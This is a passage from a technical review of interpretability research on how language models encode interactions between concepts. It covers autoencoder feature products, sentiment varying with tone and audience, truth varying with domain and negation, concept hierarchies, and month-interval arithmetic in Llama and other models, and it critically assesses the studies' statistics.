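In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested whether products of features could correct the errors of such an autoencoder. The autoencoder had 50,000 features and used activations from the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network used the feature values to predict the part of the activation that the autoencoder had missed. Its linear part gave each feature an additional vector, and its other part multiplied pairs of features.

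The second network removed 23.4% of the autoencoder's error on new text. Claflin attributes 95.5% of the correction to the linear part and 4.5% to the products. The products therefore account for about 1% of the original error ($0.234 \times 0.045$). This estimate is approximate because the 4.5% compares the average sizes of the two parts' outputs, and a larger output does not necessarily remove more error.

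In a later version, Claflin trained the autoencoder and both parts of the correction together. Claflin then put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measured how far its next-token predictions moved from the originals. Compared with the ordinary autoencoder, the linear part alone reduced this discrepancy by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%. Claflin emphasises that the products alone achieve about a sixth of the total improvement with only 3% of the parameters. But adding the products to the linear part improves the reduction by only one percentage point, and Claflin acknowledges that the two gains largely overlap.

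The interaction between concepts could be larger than these figures, because an ordinary autoencoder can represent an interaction by giving a combination its own feature. For example, a feature active only in formal medical text would let an additive decoder reproduce the formal medical cell exactly, so the products would not improve the reconstruction of that cell. With 50,000 features available, the autoencoder may have represented many interactions this way.

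Claflin also tested two concepts, formality and emotion. Another autoencoder divided the internal values of the correction network into 7,500 features, and Claflin selected the one whose activity differed most across texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Setting this feature to different values changed the model's scores for four groups of words, including formal, unemotional words such as "therefore" and casual, emotional words such as "totally". The changes showed a statistically significant interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027).

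Selecting one feature from 7,500 increases the risk of a false positive, but the test used to select it gave p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹, which is still only 0.00002 when multiplied by 7,500 to correct for the number of candidates. The feature almost certainly responds to the texts, though it could be responding to formality or emotion alone.

The later result on word scores is much weaker. Claflin reports tests at three settings of the feature, with p-values of 0.027, 0.026 and 0.040. Multiplying the smallest by three to correct for the number of tests gives 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although this correction is strict for tests this similar. The feature was also chosen because it is an extreme case. A comparison feature and the linear part of the network showed no such effect, but with so few controls we cannot tell how common the effect is among other features.

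An interaction in the word scores also doesn't establish one in the activations. Adding a fixed vector to the last activation changes each word's score by the dot product of that vector with the word's output vector. These changes need not be additive across four groups of words, even if the model encodes formality and emotion additively. If the groups are small, one or two unusual words could produce the interaction in the scores.

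Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trained an autoencoder with products of features in its decoder. The decoder adds a learned vector for each pair and each triple of active features, and the vectors for pairs are limited to 64 or 128 directions. They compared it with ordinary autoencoders in four models, using three methods of keeping the features sparse. If the products captured much variation that an additive decoder must miss, the reconstruction error should fall. The reported error rose slightly in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell slightly in three and did not change in two.

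The products did change what individual features represent. When a classifier used only one feature to recognise a property such as a text's topic or language, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 8 points higher with the new decoder. With five features, the advantage shrank to about 5.5 points. Part of the gain therefore comes from combining in one feature information that an ordinary autoencoder spreads over several.

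Koromilas and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the products represent meaningful combinations, such as "star" and "coffee" for Starbucks. The strength of a pair's product has a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features. Part of this difference follows from the definition of covariance, which is calculated from how features occur together. The researchers also had a language model rate how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Ratings of randomly chosen pairs would be the natural comparison.

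The steering experiment by Koromilas and colleagues tests only the additive part of their model, although the paper presents it as evidence for the products. For 27 combined concepts, they added the vectors of the two component features, $d_i + d_j$, to GPT-2's activations. The new autoencoder's vectors promoted the target word more than an ordinary autoencoder's did for 21 of the concepts. This result suggests that allowing for products during training can improve the estimates of the additive part.

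### The estimates on common totals

The next table converts the figures as far as possible from the published numbers. The autoencoder conversion is based on the assumption that Claflin's error values are fractions of the activations' variance, as the reported fit suggests. On that assumption, the error before correction was about 37% of the variance, and 1% of that is 0.4%.

| Interaction | Share of between-cell variation | Share of all variation |
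|---|---|---|
| Word and part of speech, six models | 10–24% | 3–8% |
| Word and grammatical role, six models | 5–9% | 2–3% |
| Four review attributes, trained code (rough estimate) | 0–5% | 0–2% |
| Products of autoencoder features (rough estimate) | not applicable | 0.4% |

Differences in study design plausibly explain the remaining gaps. Every word has its own meaning and typical contexts, so interactions between word and part of speech can arise in many ways. The review codes start from an average over all the tokens in a review, where interactions that point in different directions for different words will partly cancel. The autoencoder figure covers only what thousands of additive features leave unexplained.

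The shares also depend on which levels each study includes. Comparing the interaction with the concept's main effect avoids this problem. In Pythia 1.4B, the squared size of the interaction is nearly three times that of the main effect for nouns and verbs, but about 1.2 times for subjects and objects.

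## How tone, audience and subject domain change the encoding of another concept

None of the pairs measured so far quite matches the opening example, in which a text's register changes how a model encodes something else about it. The closest study is *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the encoded difference between positive and negative texts changes with their tone or intended reader. Claflin's single feature for formality and emotion could not settle that question. The results show that the difference does change, but the study's largest numbers measure other things.

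### Sentiment in eight styles

Du and colleagues had GPT-4o write 300 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and kept the 221 whose versions all passed their checks. Each event appears in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers). With two outcomes each, that makes $221 \times 8 \times 2 = 3{,}536$ texts of one or two sentences. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time. The change is "inadequately communicated" in the formal negative version, while the casual one includes the phrase "a confusing message". No text combines a chosen tone with a chosen audience, so the design can't be used to measure how tone and audience interact.

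The researchers ran the texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and used either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. For each event $s$ and style $u$, they subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's. They call the result a sentiment delta:

$$\Delta_{s,u} = h^{+}_{s,u} - h^{-}_{s,u}.$$

To see what this subtraction leaves, let $p$ be $+1$ for a positive text and $-1$ for a negative one. We can write any set of activations from this design as

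$$h_{s,u,p} = G_{s,u} + p\,\big(A + C_u + D_s + R_{s,u}\big).$$

$G_{s,u}$ is the average of the positive and negative versions, so it contains the main effects of style and event. $A$ is the main effect of sentiment. $C_u$ is the interaction between sentiment and style, and $D_s$ is the interaction between sentiment and event. $R_{s,u}$ is the remainder for one pair of texts. It mixes a three-way interaction with accidents of wording, because each cell holds a single text. As usual, the $C_u$ sum to zero over styles and the $D_s$ over events. The delta is then

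$$\Delta_{s,u} = 2\,\big(A + C_u + D_s + R_{s,u}\big).$$

$G_{s,u}$ cancels in the deltas, which removes the main effect of tone. If formality only added the same vector to every text, good or bad, it would not affect the deltas. A consistent difference between formal and casual deltas is therefore an interaction between sentiment and tone.

### The shared direction and the leftover

Du and colleagues averaged the deltas over 155 training events and all eight styles, then scaled the result to length one to get a shared sentiment direction. On 33 test events, they averaged the deltas over the four tones, or over the four audiences, and compared each average with the shared direction. The median cosine over layers was between 0.953 and 0.975, depending on the model and on how they read the activations. They then removed the component along the shared direction from each individual delta. The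 remainder had between 0.833 and 0.909 of the original length, or 69% to 83% of the squared length.

What remains after removing the common sentiment direction contains $C_u$, $D_s$ and $R_{s,u}$, and only $C_u$ is the interaction between sentiment and style. The size of the remainder therefore doesn't show how much of it depends on style. A late delivery and a dull film are bad in different ways, so $D_s$ could be large even if style made no difference.

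In fact, both figures could arise with $C_u = 0$. For the last token in Llama, the shared direction captures 24.4% of the squared length of a delta, which makes the leftover about 3.1 times as large as the shared part. Suppose the leftover belongs entirely to individual events and has an unrelated direction in each. Averaging over 33 test events shrinks its squared length to $3.1/33 \approx 0.094$ of the shared part, and averaging over 155 training events shrinks it to 0.02. The expected cosine is

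$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.094 \times 1.02}} \approx 0.95.$$

If the leftover is instead entirely specific to individual pairs of texts, the averages cover 132 and 1,240 pairs, and the expected cosine is about 0.99. The reported values for this case, 0.957 for tone and 0.966 for audience, lie between the two expected cosines.

The cosine could also be high even if the interaction were large. If each $C_u$ were as long as $A$ and perpendicular to it, every tone's delta would point 45 degrees away from the shared direction. But differences among the four tones cancel in their average, so the average could still align perfectly with that direction. Averaging over a family of styles can reveal only how the tones as a group differ from the audiences.

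Earlier work on sentiment leaves the same ambiguity. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing a single direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), removing one sentiment axis from Qwen3-4B lowered a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, only from 0.909 to 0.907. The second test trained a new probe after the removal, so the probe could use any sentiment information that remained, whereas the first did not retrain the model. Neither test varied style, so the information outside the removed direction could be specific to certain styles, certain topics or neither.

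The published figures therefore do not give the sentiment-by-style share of the variation, but the dataset could be used to estimate it. Applying the split-half method to each style's average delta minus the overall average would estimate the squared length of $2C_u$. Dividing the average of these estimates by the average squared length of a delta would give the share.

### Evidence for an interaction

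A classification test on the leftovers gives better evidence. Du and colleagues assigned each test leftover to the tone, or the audience, whose average leftover in the training events was nearest. They compared the accuracy with what they got after shuffling the style labels within each event. The shuffle preserves $A$ and $D_s$, so those parts cannot produce a consistent gain. The table shows the median over layers of the real accuracy minus the 95th percentile of the shuffled accuracies.

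| Model | Activation | Tone | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Average over tokens | 17 points | 5 points |
| Mistral | Average over tokens | 22 points | 20 points |
| Gemma | Average over tokens | 11 points | 14 points |
| Llama | Last token | 33 points | 33 points |
| Mistral | Last token | 35 points | 28 points |
| Gemma | Last token | 36 points | 28 points |

Guessing among four tones gives 25% accuracy, so accuracy at the last token must be about 58% or higher. Style therefore changes the sentiment step in all three models. The accuracy does not measure the size of this change, since even a small difference can be detected if it recurs across events. Because the test removes the shared direction, it would also miss the effect if enthusiastic text only lengthened the sentiment step along that direction.

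The interaction between four tones and two polarities can span at most three directions. At the last token, one direction captures 67% to 82% of the squared differences among the average leftovers of a family's four styles, and two capture 90% to 95%. An even spread across three directions would give 33% and 67%. The directions found in the training events also match those found in the test events much better than they do when the labels are shuffled.

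Du and colleagues removed these three directions from the test leftovers and measured how well the styles still separated. Between 46% and 64% of the separation remained. Removing three random directions had almost no effect, but three random directions rarely matter in a space with thousands of dimensions. A stricter control, which removed directions estimated from shuffled labels, left 97% to 99% of the separation. The test confirms that the directions carry over to new events, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them, because it was done only on stored vectors.

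### What the steering test injects

In the paper's steering experiment, each prompt asked Llama for a sentence in one tone, and the researchers added a vector for another tone at layer 20 while it wrote. GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with four alternatives, written with no vector, a random vector, a vector for a wrong tone or a vector for the opposite tone. It picked the steered sentence in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, picked the steered sentence in 93.6% of the same comparisons. The requested sentiment remained in 150 of 152 steered sentences (98.7%).

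Du and colleagues present this as a test of the structure left over in the sentiment deltas, but the injected vectors come from a different calculation. For each tone, they averaged the activations over events and over both polarities, then subtracted the average over all four tones. In the expansion above, the average over the two polarities is

$$\tfrac12\big(h_{s,u,+1} + h_{s,u,-1}\big) = G_{s,u}.$$

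The interaction $C_u$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving the main effect of tone. Any component of that effect along the sentiment direction was also removed. Steering changed the sentences' tone but not their sentiment, as one would expect if the two were additive.

To test whether the model uses the interaction, one could turn a formal sentence into a casual one by adding the tone vector and then adding $C_{\text{casual}} - C_{\text{formal}}$ for a positive outcome or subtracting it for a negative one. If the result read as more natural than with the tone vector alone, the model would be using the interaction.

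A small check on human writing has the same limitation, as it does not show whether the sentiment step changes with tone in such writing. One person wrote 40 sentences about ten test events. Llama's formal–casual direction ordered 18 of the 20 matched pairs correctly, against an average of 10 for random directions, so the tone direction is unlikely to be an artifact of GPT-4o's prose.

### Word choice in generated texts

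Much of the interaction could come from vocabulary. GPT-4o wrote every text in the main dataset, and the words it uses for praise and complaint change with the tone. The casual complaint mentions a "confusing message" and the formal one does not, while the casual and formal versions of the positive text differ in other words. Such word choices, like "meds" in casual medical text, create an interaction before the first layer runs.

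The pattern over layers is some evidence that the classification test detects more than vocabulary. When activations are averaged over all tokens, the test gives weak results in early layers and better ones later. Vocabulary alone should have produced a clear signal from the start, because an average of starting vectors directly reflects which words a text contains. But later layers may amplify a small lexical difference, and Du and colleagues report no measurement on the starting vectors. Reading only the last token does not rule out vocabulary either, even if that token is always a full stop, because the 2023 sentiment study found that models collect sentiment information at commas and other neutral tokens, and this information can still depend on the earlier words.

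Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, avoid the problem by measuring the same words in every prompt. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that directed attention to the word's category, perceptual properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge. Subtracting a word's activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in one of the others cancels the word's main effect. If the effects of word and prompt were additive, this difference would be the same vector for every word in a given prompt.

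The words moved in clearly different directions. Their average squared angle from the common direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Some of the variation followed meaning, with concrete words staying closer to the common direction than abstract ones. Sampling noise doesn't explain the variation, because each cell contains one fixed prompt. But each kind of context had only one wording, so the interaction may be partly specific to those sentences.

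Generated texts can also make a concept appear more uniform than it is. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from two million generated stories in ten genres. When they left one genre out, the resulting direction still ranked that genre's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.999. A direction can pass this kind of ranking test despite a substantial interaction, as the earlier example with 100% accuracy on casual text showed. The directions also worked across two story generators, but both were language models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which uses texts from 14 models for 17 concepts including formality and sentiment, warns that such texts may reflect a shared habit in how models write contrasts. It describes, but does not carry out,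 a check with human-written texts of matched register.

### Truth in different domains

Subject domain changes how a model encodes truth, much as tone changes how it encodes sentiment. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among the five. The team then removed the directions that worked in every domain and trained new probes on one domain at a time. The new probes were still accurate in their own domain but fell to near chance in the others. A direction that separates true from false statements in only one domain is an interaction between truth and domain.

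A shared direction can exist even when directions from different domains look unrelated. Suppose the true-minus-false step in domain $d$ is $A + C_d$, where each $C_d$ is three times as long as $A$ and orthogonal to $A$ and to the other $C_d$. The cosine between two domains' steps is then $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, yet $A$ separates true from false in every domain. Ying and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies, which took poor transfer between domains as proof that no general truth direction exists. They suggest that the same may be true of sentiment.

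However, their worst failure of transfer could come from additive effects of two correlated factors, without any interaction. They asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements became the expected ones. A probe trained on these data reached an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. Suppose truth adds $\pm T$ to the activation and being expected adds $\pm E$. True statements are usually also the expected ones, so the difference between true and false activations is $2(T+E)$ in ordinary data but $2(T-E)$ under the dishonest instruction. These differences point in broadly opposite directions when $E$ is longer than $T$, just as they would if an interaction outweighed a main effect.

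Comparisons between domains also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. A comparison at a layer between the two would find a strong truth direction for factual tasks and almost none for reasoning tasks, even if the directions agreed in later layers.

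### Hierarchies that keep their shape

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied trees of concepts in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. In the location tree, for example, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. For each domain and depth, they estimated a linear map that approximates how a model gets from an item's activation to its parent's activation at a later layer. Inverting the map gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

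They tested these directions for accuracy and causality. Accuracy is how often the direction with the largest dot product belongs to the item's true parent. To test causality, they edited activations. At "Paris", for instance, they subtracted "part of France" and added "part of Germany", then checked whether the model now considered Germany more likely. Within a domain, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52 to 0.93 on accuracy and 0.35 to 0.67 on causality, on branches of the tree not used to fit the maps.

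When the researchers applied a map from one domain to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. The maps read from subspaces of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, which also overlapped less between domains than within them. Noise may explain part of the low overlap, because each map came from only eight examples. Using a different method, Scherbakov and colleagues found that two directions computed from eight stories per side had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.99 for directions from separate halves of their full set of 1,000.

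Sakata and colleagues nevertheless found a similar internal structure in every domain. An encoding's shape, in this sense, is the set of distances between its points, which is also how *Context Is King* (2026) defines the geometry of a group of concepts. Directions can change while distances stay the same. Suppose that activations had four numbers and that three depths of a tree had these means:

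| Depth | Locations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 4) |

In both domains the points form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. But the step from depth 1 to depth 2 is $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ for locations and $(0, 0, 3, 0)$ for organisms, which are perpendicular, and the interaction is as large as the main effect of depth. With five domains, each in its own perpendicular subspace, the interaction would be four times as large as the main effect. The triangles would also have the same shape if the means were additive, because changing the domain would then shift the triangle without rotating it. The same shape can therefore occur with no interaction or with a very large one.

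Sakata and colleagues compared shapes using persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the radii at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The result depends only on the distances between points, so rotating or moving the whole set does not change it. The average difference between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and non-hierarchical nouns from ordinary text.

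The baseline makes this gap hard to interpret. The hierarchy points were averaged directions, passed through the inverted map and scaled to length one, whereas the nouns were activations taken directly from the model. This processing changes the distances between points whether or not they form a hierarchy. Directions computed the same way from shuffled parents would be a fairer comparison.

The study also cannot provide an interaction share, because parents and domains do not form a crossed design. For example, nothing in the tree of organisms corresponds to Japan. Only depth recurs in every domain, and measuring its interaction with domain would require comparing the average activations at each depth.

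## Interactions that hold a computed answer

Tone and sentiment may interact only because people use different words to complain in formal and casual text, and a model need not use that interaction. In some tasks, however, the answer depends on how inputs combine, in a way that only an interaction can represent.

### When both main effects are zero

The simplest case is XOR, the pattern behind "not bad" and "not good". A unit that computes it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is present. Averaged over the second input, the output is 0.5 whether the first is present or absent, and the same holds with the inputs swapped. Neither input therefore has a main effect, and the interaction of ±0.5 accounts for all the variation between the four input combinations. A researcher who compared the averages with and without each input would conclude that the unit responds to neither.

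Negated statements of fact have the same pattern. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true because the claim inside it is false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate the activation at the end of such a statement by

$$h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one, and $\mu$ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity. The vector $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) obtains both from the four cell means. It computes the true-minus-false difference separately for affirmative and negated statements, then takes the sum of the two differences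 for $t_G$ and the gap between them for $t_P$.

In this equation, $t_G$ is the main effect of truth and $t_P$ is the interaction between truth and polarity. But the inputs are the claim and the "not". Let $f$ be $+1$ if the claim is true without the "not" and $-1$ if it is false. Then $\tau = fp$, and because $p^2 = 1$, $\tau p = f$. The same activations are therefore

$$h = \mu + fp\,t_G + f\,t_P.$$

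Now $t_P$ is the main effect of the claim, and $t_G$ is the interaction between the claim and the polarity. Both versions are valid, because an interaction between two inputs can be the main effect of a quantity that the model computes from them.

The second version matches the order in which the directions appear in Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and $t_G$ dominated in later layers. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity. The second equation suggests more specifically that early probes capture whether the city is in the named country, before the model has combined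 this with the "not".

### The interval between two months

XOR is also subtraction on a calendar with two months, where the interval is 0 if the months match and 1 if they differ. Only an interaction can represent the interval on a twelve-month calendar too, as the January and March example showed.

Arora and colleagues looked for such intervals in their three-month prompts, which present the months as dates of an event. The interval between the first two months is $r = B - A$, and the answer is $D = C + r$, modulo 12. They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months in each of ten wordings, which differed in the person's name, the kind of event and the day of the month.

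Excluding prompts that repeat a month, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the correct month first in 62.2% of prompts and among its top three in 85.4%. Guessing would give about 8% and 25%. Arora and colleagues mostly report the top-three figure because it depends less on the length of the interval.

They recorded the activation at the last token after each of the model's 32 layers and split it into the eight terms of the three-factor decomposition, separately for each wording. Within a wording, each cell has one prompt, which always produces the same activation, so the terms contain no sampling noise. Comparing the ten wordings shows how much the results depend on phrasing.

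### Does the interaction follow the interval?

The A–B interaction could in principle differ for each of the 144 pairs of months. If it encodes only the interval, its vector for January and March should equal its vector for February and April. To measure this, one can group the vectors $h_{AB}$ by interval and average within each group, which gives twelve vectors $\bar h_r$. The mode fraction is then

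$$\frac{\operatorname{avg}_r \lVert \bar h_r\rVert^2}{\operatorname{avg}_{A,B} \lVert h_{AB}\rVert^2}.$$

The mode fraction is 1 if the vector depends only on the interval, and lower if pairs with the same interval have different vectors. For example, suppose each vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first is shared by all pairs with the same interval and has squared length 4. The second is specific to the pair, has squared length 1, and averages to zero over the pairs with the same interval. The mode fraction is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

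Arora and colleagues define the measure with a Fourier transform and prove that the two definitions agree. The transform writes the interaction as a sum of waves over the 12-by-12 table of month pairs, with frequencies $k_A$ and $k_B$ along its two sides. A pattern that depends only on $B - A$ does not change when both months shift by the same amount. Only waves with $k_A = -k_B$ (modulo 12) have this property, so the mode fraction is the share of the interaction's squared size in those waves.

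The wave version also gives the mode fraction expected by chance. An interaction sums to zero along every row and column, so it contains no waves with a frequency of zero on either side, which leaves $11 \times 11 = 121$ possible waves. Only 11 of them satisfy the condition, so a random interaction would have a mode fraction of about 0.09. For the three-way interaction and the answer $D$, 11 of the $11^3 = 1{,}331$ waves satisfy it, so the fraction expected by chance is about 0.008.

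A negligible term could have a high mode fraction, so Arora and colleagues also report each term's energy fraction, its interaction share of the variation between prompts with the same wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three pairwise interactions follow the difference between their two months well before layer 17. The A–B share peaks at layer 15 and falls from about layer 17, where the three-way share rises steeply and the three-way interaction begins to follow the answer.

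Prompts that repeat a month should be analyzed separately. At layer 15 in one wording, the average A–B vector had a length of 7.4 when the two months were the same and between 2.3 and 5.9 otherwise. Squaring these averages suggests that the one month pair in twelve that repeats a month accounts for about 30% of the A–B interaction's squared size, and for more than half in each of the other two pairwise interactions. These vectors may partly encode that a month has occurred twice. Arora and colleagues leave these prompts out of their main figures because they inflate the mode fractions.

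### Removing and keeping single terms

To find out which interactions the model uses, Arora and colleagues changed the last token's activation at one layer and let the rest of the model run normally. In one experiment they subtracted a single interaction, and in the other they kept only the grand mean and a single interaction. The table shows the effects on top-three accuracy.

| Interaction | Quantity it follows | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
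|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | Interval $B - A$ | Largest drop at layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
| B–C | Difference $C - B$ | Little change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |
| C–A | Difference $A - C$ | Little change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |
| A–B–C | Answer $D$, from layer 18 | Sharp drop after layer 17 | Accuracy exceeds the unmodified model's after layer 17 |

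The effects depend on the layer because the intervention doesn't change the activations at the month tokens. After an intervention at an early layer, later attention components can retrieve the months again and repeat the calculation. Arora and colleagues measured this recovery by keeping only the grand mean. Before layer 17, adding the three-way interaction to the mean made little difference to accuracy.

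The same recovery explains how the A–B interaction can be enough at layer 15, although it contains nothing about $C$. The model must get $C$ from the earlier tokens after that layer, when it can no longer readily replace a missing interval. When Arora and colleagues removed the A–B interaction at layer 15 and recomputed the decomposition in the layers above, the three-way interaction did not rise as usual at layer 18. It followed the answer slightly better in later layers, but its share of the variation stayed far below normal. The three-way interaction therefore depends on the earlier A–B one.

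Keeping only the three-way interaction and the mean gave better results than the unmodified model, which Arora and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the other terms interfere with the calculation in the last few layers. This is plausible near the output, where the scores are almost a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. When any two of the three months are fixed, all twelve answers are equally common, so the main effects and pairwise interactions can favour some months over others but cannot favour the correct one on average. The result does not provide a ready-made way to make the model more accurate, because isolating the three-way interaction requires averages over the whole set of prompts and knowledge of which three months the current prompt contains.

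In the last layers, these interactions contain all the information this activation holds about the answer. Removing the three-way interaction near the end of the model reduced accuracy almost to chance, even though the main effects of all three months were still present. A researcher looking for a "March" direction would discard this information as noise, because averaging over the other two months cancels every interaction.

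### Organised but unused

The C–A interaction holds information that could help compute the answer, but the model does not use it. The answer equals $B + (C - A)$ as well as $C + (B - A)$, so the model could have found the interval from January to May and added it to March. The C–A interaction tracks the difference $C - A$, but removing the interaction has little effect.

Size may explain part of the contrast. At layer 15, the squared average length of the A–B interaction is about 2.3 times that of the C–A interaction and about five times that of the B–C interaction, so removing the A–B interaction changes the activation more. Removing random vectors of the same length as the A–B interactions would show how much of the damage comes from size alone.

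Pairwise interactions could closely follow differences between months in two controls whose tasks did not involve those differences. In one, the prompt listed three talks with their dates, and the model had to give the date of the second. In the other, the model had to give only the month after $C$. The pairwise interactions accounted for small shares of the variation in both controls, and the three-way interaction remained negligible.

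A likely source is the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) find that the frequency with which two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that such a symmetry determines how word embeddings arrange the months, and report that their predictions also match language models. A model could therefore encode differences between months because of how often they appear together, without using those differences to answer a question.

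Probes can also easily read interactions that the model doesn't use. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy network for computing the "and" of pairs of inputs, discusses Marks's observation that linear readouts for the XOR of two concepts are common in models. Marks argued that this should make probes fail in new conditions. A probe trained to detect one concept using only texts that lack a second could instead learn the XOR of the two, because the XOR matches the first concept on those texts. The probe would then be wrong whenever the second concept was present.

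In the toy network, both the first input and the XOR are readable, but reading the XOR takes a weight vector about 2.4 times as long. Most methods for training probes penalise large weights, so they would tend to favour the first input. This explains how an XOR can be readable while probes still generalise to some extent. It also means that a successful XOR probe is weak evidence that the model computes the XOR for a purpose.

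### Steering and transfer between domains

Removing an interaction shows that the model needs it, but the damage could come from some property of the vectors other than the interval. Arora and colleagues tested the interval directly by adding

$$\bar h_{r+\delta} - \bar h_r$$

to the last token's activation. If the model uses the interval, this should move the answer by $\delta$ months. With $\delta = 4$, for example, the answer to the prompt about January, March and May should change from July to November. The interval vectors raised the score of the shifted answer most at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, they lost much of their effect, and vectors averaged by answer instead of interval became effective. The model therefore uses the quantity by which the vectors are organised.

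These are ordinary steering vectors. Among prompts with a given interval, each of the three months takes every value equally often, so the main effects and all interactions except A–B cancel from the average. The formula therefore equals the average activation for prompts with interval $r + \delta$ minus the average for prompts with interval $r$. As with truth and negation, an interaction between the input months is a main effect of the interval.

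The interval vectors also work in a different domain. Arora and colleagues replaced the A–B interaction in the months prompts with one from similar prompts about times from 1 to 12 o'clock, matching January to 1 o'clock and so on. This restored the accuracy lost by removing the original interaction, and steering with the hours vectors showed a similar pattern across layers. In the Llama models, putting the hours interaction into months prompts raised accuracy above the unmodified model's, but the reverse substitution reduced accuracy.

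The three-way interaction transferred much less reliably. It transferred considerably better when the researchers first rotated one domain's vectors to line up with the other's, using 11 dimensions for the months and hours. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the wordings and tested it on the rest. The two domains therefore seem to arrange their answers in the same way but along different directions, as one might expect close to the output, where the model must produce the name of a month in one case and a number in the other.

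In all seven models and every domain tested, removing the A–B interaction impaired performance in earlier layers than removing the three-way interaction did. Removing the other two interactions had little or no effect. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 3 and 24 billion parameters. The domains were months, weekdays, musical notes and, for the Llama models only, hours. In the Gemma models, the shift from the A–B interaction to the three-way interaction happened over several layers instead of abruptly.

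### How the model computes the answer

Even an interaction that the model uses does not show how the model computed it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B on simpler questions, such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February, even though it encodes months in a circle, rather than moving six places around that circle.

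Feucht and colleagues found where this happens by copying small parts of an activation from one prompt into another. Just before the feedforward component of layer 18, replacing the part that encodes the month or the number of months changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases. Just after it, replacing the month part succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while replacing the part that encodes the answer worked almost every time. However, they could not reliably find a circular arrangement of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

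Copying activations between questions about months and plain sums showed that the model held the ordinary sum before converting it to a month. When researchers copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a months question, the model tended to answer February, the month corresponding to 14. When they copied from a months question into a plain sum, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

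Most of the calculation takes place in 28 of the layer's feedforward units, about 0.2% of them. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other feedforward units left it at 86%. Each unit takes two readings of the activation, passes one through a smooth curve, and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28, one reading responds to the month and the other to the number of months to add. If both average to zero over their inputs, their product is purely an interaction.

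The three-way interaction in Arora and colleagues' prompts also starts to follow the answer at layer 18, and they suggest that the two findings may be connected. In their prompts, however, the model has to infer the interval. If it then uses the same addition, its activations at layer 18 could distinguish sums of 9 and 21, but grouping the vectors by final month would average the two together. The mode fraction measures how closely the vectors follow the chosen quantity, but a related quantity may describe the calculation better.

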